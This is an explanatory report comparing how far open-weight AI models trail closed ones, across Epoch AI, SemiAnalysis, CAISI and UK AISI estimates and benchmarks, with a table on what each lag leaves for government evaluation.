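Epoch AI compared models' scores on individual tests in an analysis last updated in February 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 beat the best downloadable model of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points. On MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a collection of competition problems, o1 led by 29 points. DeepSeek then released R1, which came within 2 points of the new leader on MATH Level 5, OpenAI's o3-mini.

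A gap in points measures how much better closed models score on a given date, while a gap in months measures how much later open-weight models reach the same score. A larger gap in points does not always take longer to close. The 29-point gap in mathematics nearly vanished within two months of o1's full release, but a gap of a few points can last much longer if the remaining questions are hard. An official who wants to know how long there is to prepare needs the gap in months. The gap in points is more useful for judging how much an open-weight release would add to what people can already download.

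The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a statistical model to estimate each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. Epoch then plots the best closed score and the best open-weight score over time, as two lines that rise in steps. The vertical distance between the lines on any date is the gap in points, and the horizontal distance at any score is the lag.

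In October 2025, Epoch AI averaged the horizontal distance between the two staircases over the range of scores that both cover. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, reported in the headline as "around 3 months". The average vertical distance was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference was not statistically significant. Under this rule, DeepSeek-V2 was the first open-weight model to catch up with GPT-4, with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126. It did so after about 14 months, two months before Llama 3.1 405B was released.

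The three-month average covers January 2023 to October 2025, and nearly two-thirds of that period came before Epoch's November 2024 report. If the lag had been a year until then and fallen sharply afterwards, the earlier months should have pulled the average well above three. Much of the apparent fall must therefore come from how the lag was measured. The index merges tests on which open models lagged by very different amounts, and the rule on ties shortens some of the lags. Because the average is taken over scores, the long delay in matching GPT-4 also counts only for the range of scores that GPT-4 had reached and open models had not.

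R1's result in mathematics suggests that some of the catching up was real. Epoch's two headline figures cannot be subtracted from each other to show how much, because they come from different methods. Epoch would have to apply one method to both periods.

The May 2026 estimate uses another calculation. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average time since that date was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. To test significance, Epoch redrew its benchmark scores at random many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the redraws.

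The test is lenient. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The margins of error are wide enough that the test might treat the two as level. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

Epoch described four months as slightly more than the October figure, but the two are hard to compare. Suppose one closed model leads from January until a clearly better one replaces it in June, and an open-weight model matches the older one in July. The October method counts from the older model's release, so it gives a lag of six months. The daily method gives one month, because the older model was still the best closed model until June. Four months also falls inside the October interval, so these figures are weak evidence that the lag grew.

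Scores in points are also hard to compare over time, because Epoch refits the whole scale as new results arrive. GPT-5 was almost 6 points ahead of OpenAI's o3 in the October data but less than 3 points ahead in the May data. New results can also change the measured lag for past months. In October, Epoch warned that the current gap probably looked too large because it could not yet score recent open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b. Later scores confirmed this, but because of a Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released in July, which scored well above DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025. gpt-oss-120b scored slightly below R1.

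### Several lags for the same release

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. For each open-weight release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind. It was 16 months behind GPT-4 in the comparison that Epoch used for its one-year figure, and on the ECI it tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was a month older.

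These figures are compatible because Llama 3.1 405B was better than GPT-4, and the shorter lags compare it with the newest closed model it equalled. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, 71 days before Llama 3.1 405B came out. Raschka's chart starts that May, so an earlier match may fall outside it.

The choice of test matters as much as the choice of closed model. In Raschka's comparison, R1 was 130 days (about four months) behind, counting from the release of OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, used a composite of reasoning tests and found that open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which they did when DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. On the coding tasks of WeirdML, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, no open-weight model had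 caught up with o1 after 11 months.

By December 2026, the leading open-weight model in Raschka's comparison was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release.

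### Private tests

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, who produced Epoch's May 2026 estimate, warned that it may understate the lag because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders cannot see.

The 2026 study that shares its title with Epoch's report measured the lag on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, at a series of thresholds usually five percentage points apart. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The lag had grown on both kinds since its low point around the release of R1. Almost all the data came from Epoch's benchmarking hub, so the study is a new analysis of much the same evidence, not an independent check on it.

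The researchers suspected that open developers either failed to remove test questions from their training data or trained their models to do well on particular public tests. They added, as speculation, that the lag in real work might be longer still, because developers also train on the general kinds of task that appear in private tests.

The private figure may be too high. To keep their questions secret, some testers send them to outside hosting companies instead of the model's developer. Those companies sometimes run open-weight models badly, which lowers the models' scores and makes the lag look longer. Some of the private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI sponsors FrontierMath and has had access to part of it, and any advantage from that access would make the best closed models look further ahead than they are.

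### Official estimates

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that replaced the AI Safety Institute, also measures the lag. CAISI notes that the AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. It therefore compares Chinese models with American ones rather than open models with closed ones. In 2026 the two comparisons differed little in practice, because the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and the strongest closed ones were American.

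CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and a method from educational testing, in which the chance that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

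probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated all abilities and difficulties together and gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

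The two models were close on familiar public tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond against 96% for GPT-5.5, and 97% against 100% on one set of mathematics problems. On PortBench, a non-public test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, it scored 44% against 78%. This larger gap fits the explanation that developers prepare their models for public tests. But V4 Pro also scored only about 32% against 71% on a public collection of hacking challenges, so whether a test is public cannot explain the whole difference. Easy tests also understate gaps, because every strong model scores near the top.

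Poor hosting probably does not explain CAISI's result, because the centre ran V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. It also chose its tests before seeing the results. This seems the hardest of the 2026 estimates to dismiss, although it covers only one model.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gave shorter lags for another Chinese open-weight model. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

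The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model was four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole computer networks, which require a long series of correct steps. AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. Its earlier internal tests had found lags of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The cybersecurity lag therefore appears to have shrunk during a period when the study of 17 benchmarks found a growing lag.

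Epoch's later work found longer lags on two particular skills than the four-month average on the general index. In September 2026, it found a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. In October, Alexander Barry applied an ECI built for cybersecurity to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

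### What different lags would leave for government

Suppose that a government needs nine months to evaluate a new capability and act on what it finds, starting when a company releases a closed model with that capability. The nine months are an assumption for illustration, not an estimate of how fast any agency works.

| Lag | Where a lag of this length comes from | Position when the work is done |
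|---|---|---|
| 16 months | GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B | 7 months to spare |
| 12 months | Epoch's round figure from November 2024 | 3 months to spare |
| 9 months | Middle of the range on private tests | No time to spare |
| 4 months | Epoch's average on the ECI in 2026 | 5 months late |

If the lag is one year, the government could finish its evaluation with about three months to spare. If the lag matches the latest ECI average, the government would still be evaluating the capability when anyone could download a model that had it. Even with Epoch's stricter six-month version, it would finish three months late. In either of the last two cases, it would do better to start on defences before completing the evaluation, or to work faster.

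Measuring the lag from public release leaves out the time a closed model spends inside its company. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, which would extend the 16 months to about 23. Assuming that training of Anthropic's Mythos ended in mid-February 2026, they estimate that Fable was released 114 days later. If a government could test a model from the end of training, a delay of that length would extend a four-month lag to nearly eight months, which is still more than a month too short. The extra time doesn't help a government that does not know the model exists. Some closed models are never released, and in those cases the public record understates how far ahead the closed developers are.

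Past lags are also an uncertain guide to the next one. AISI cautioned that its figure of four to seven months was not a prediction of when open-weight models would match the jump in hacking ability that it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Three months after that jump, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. By late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.
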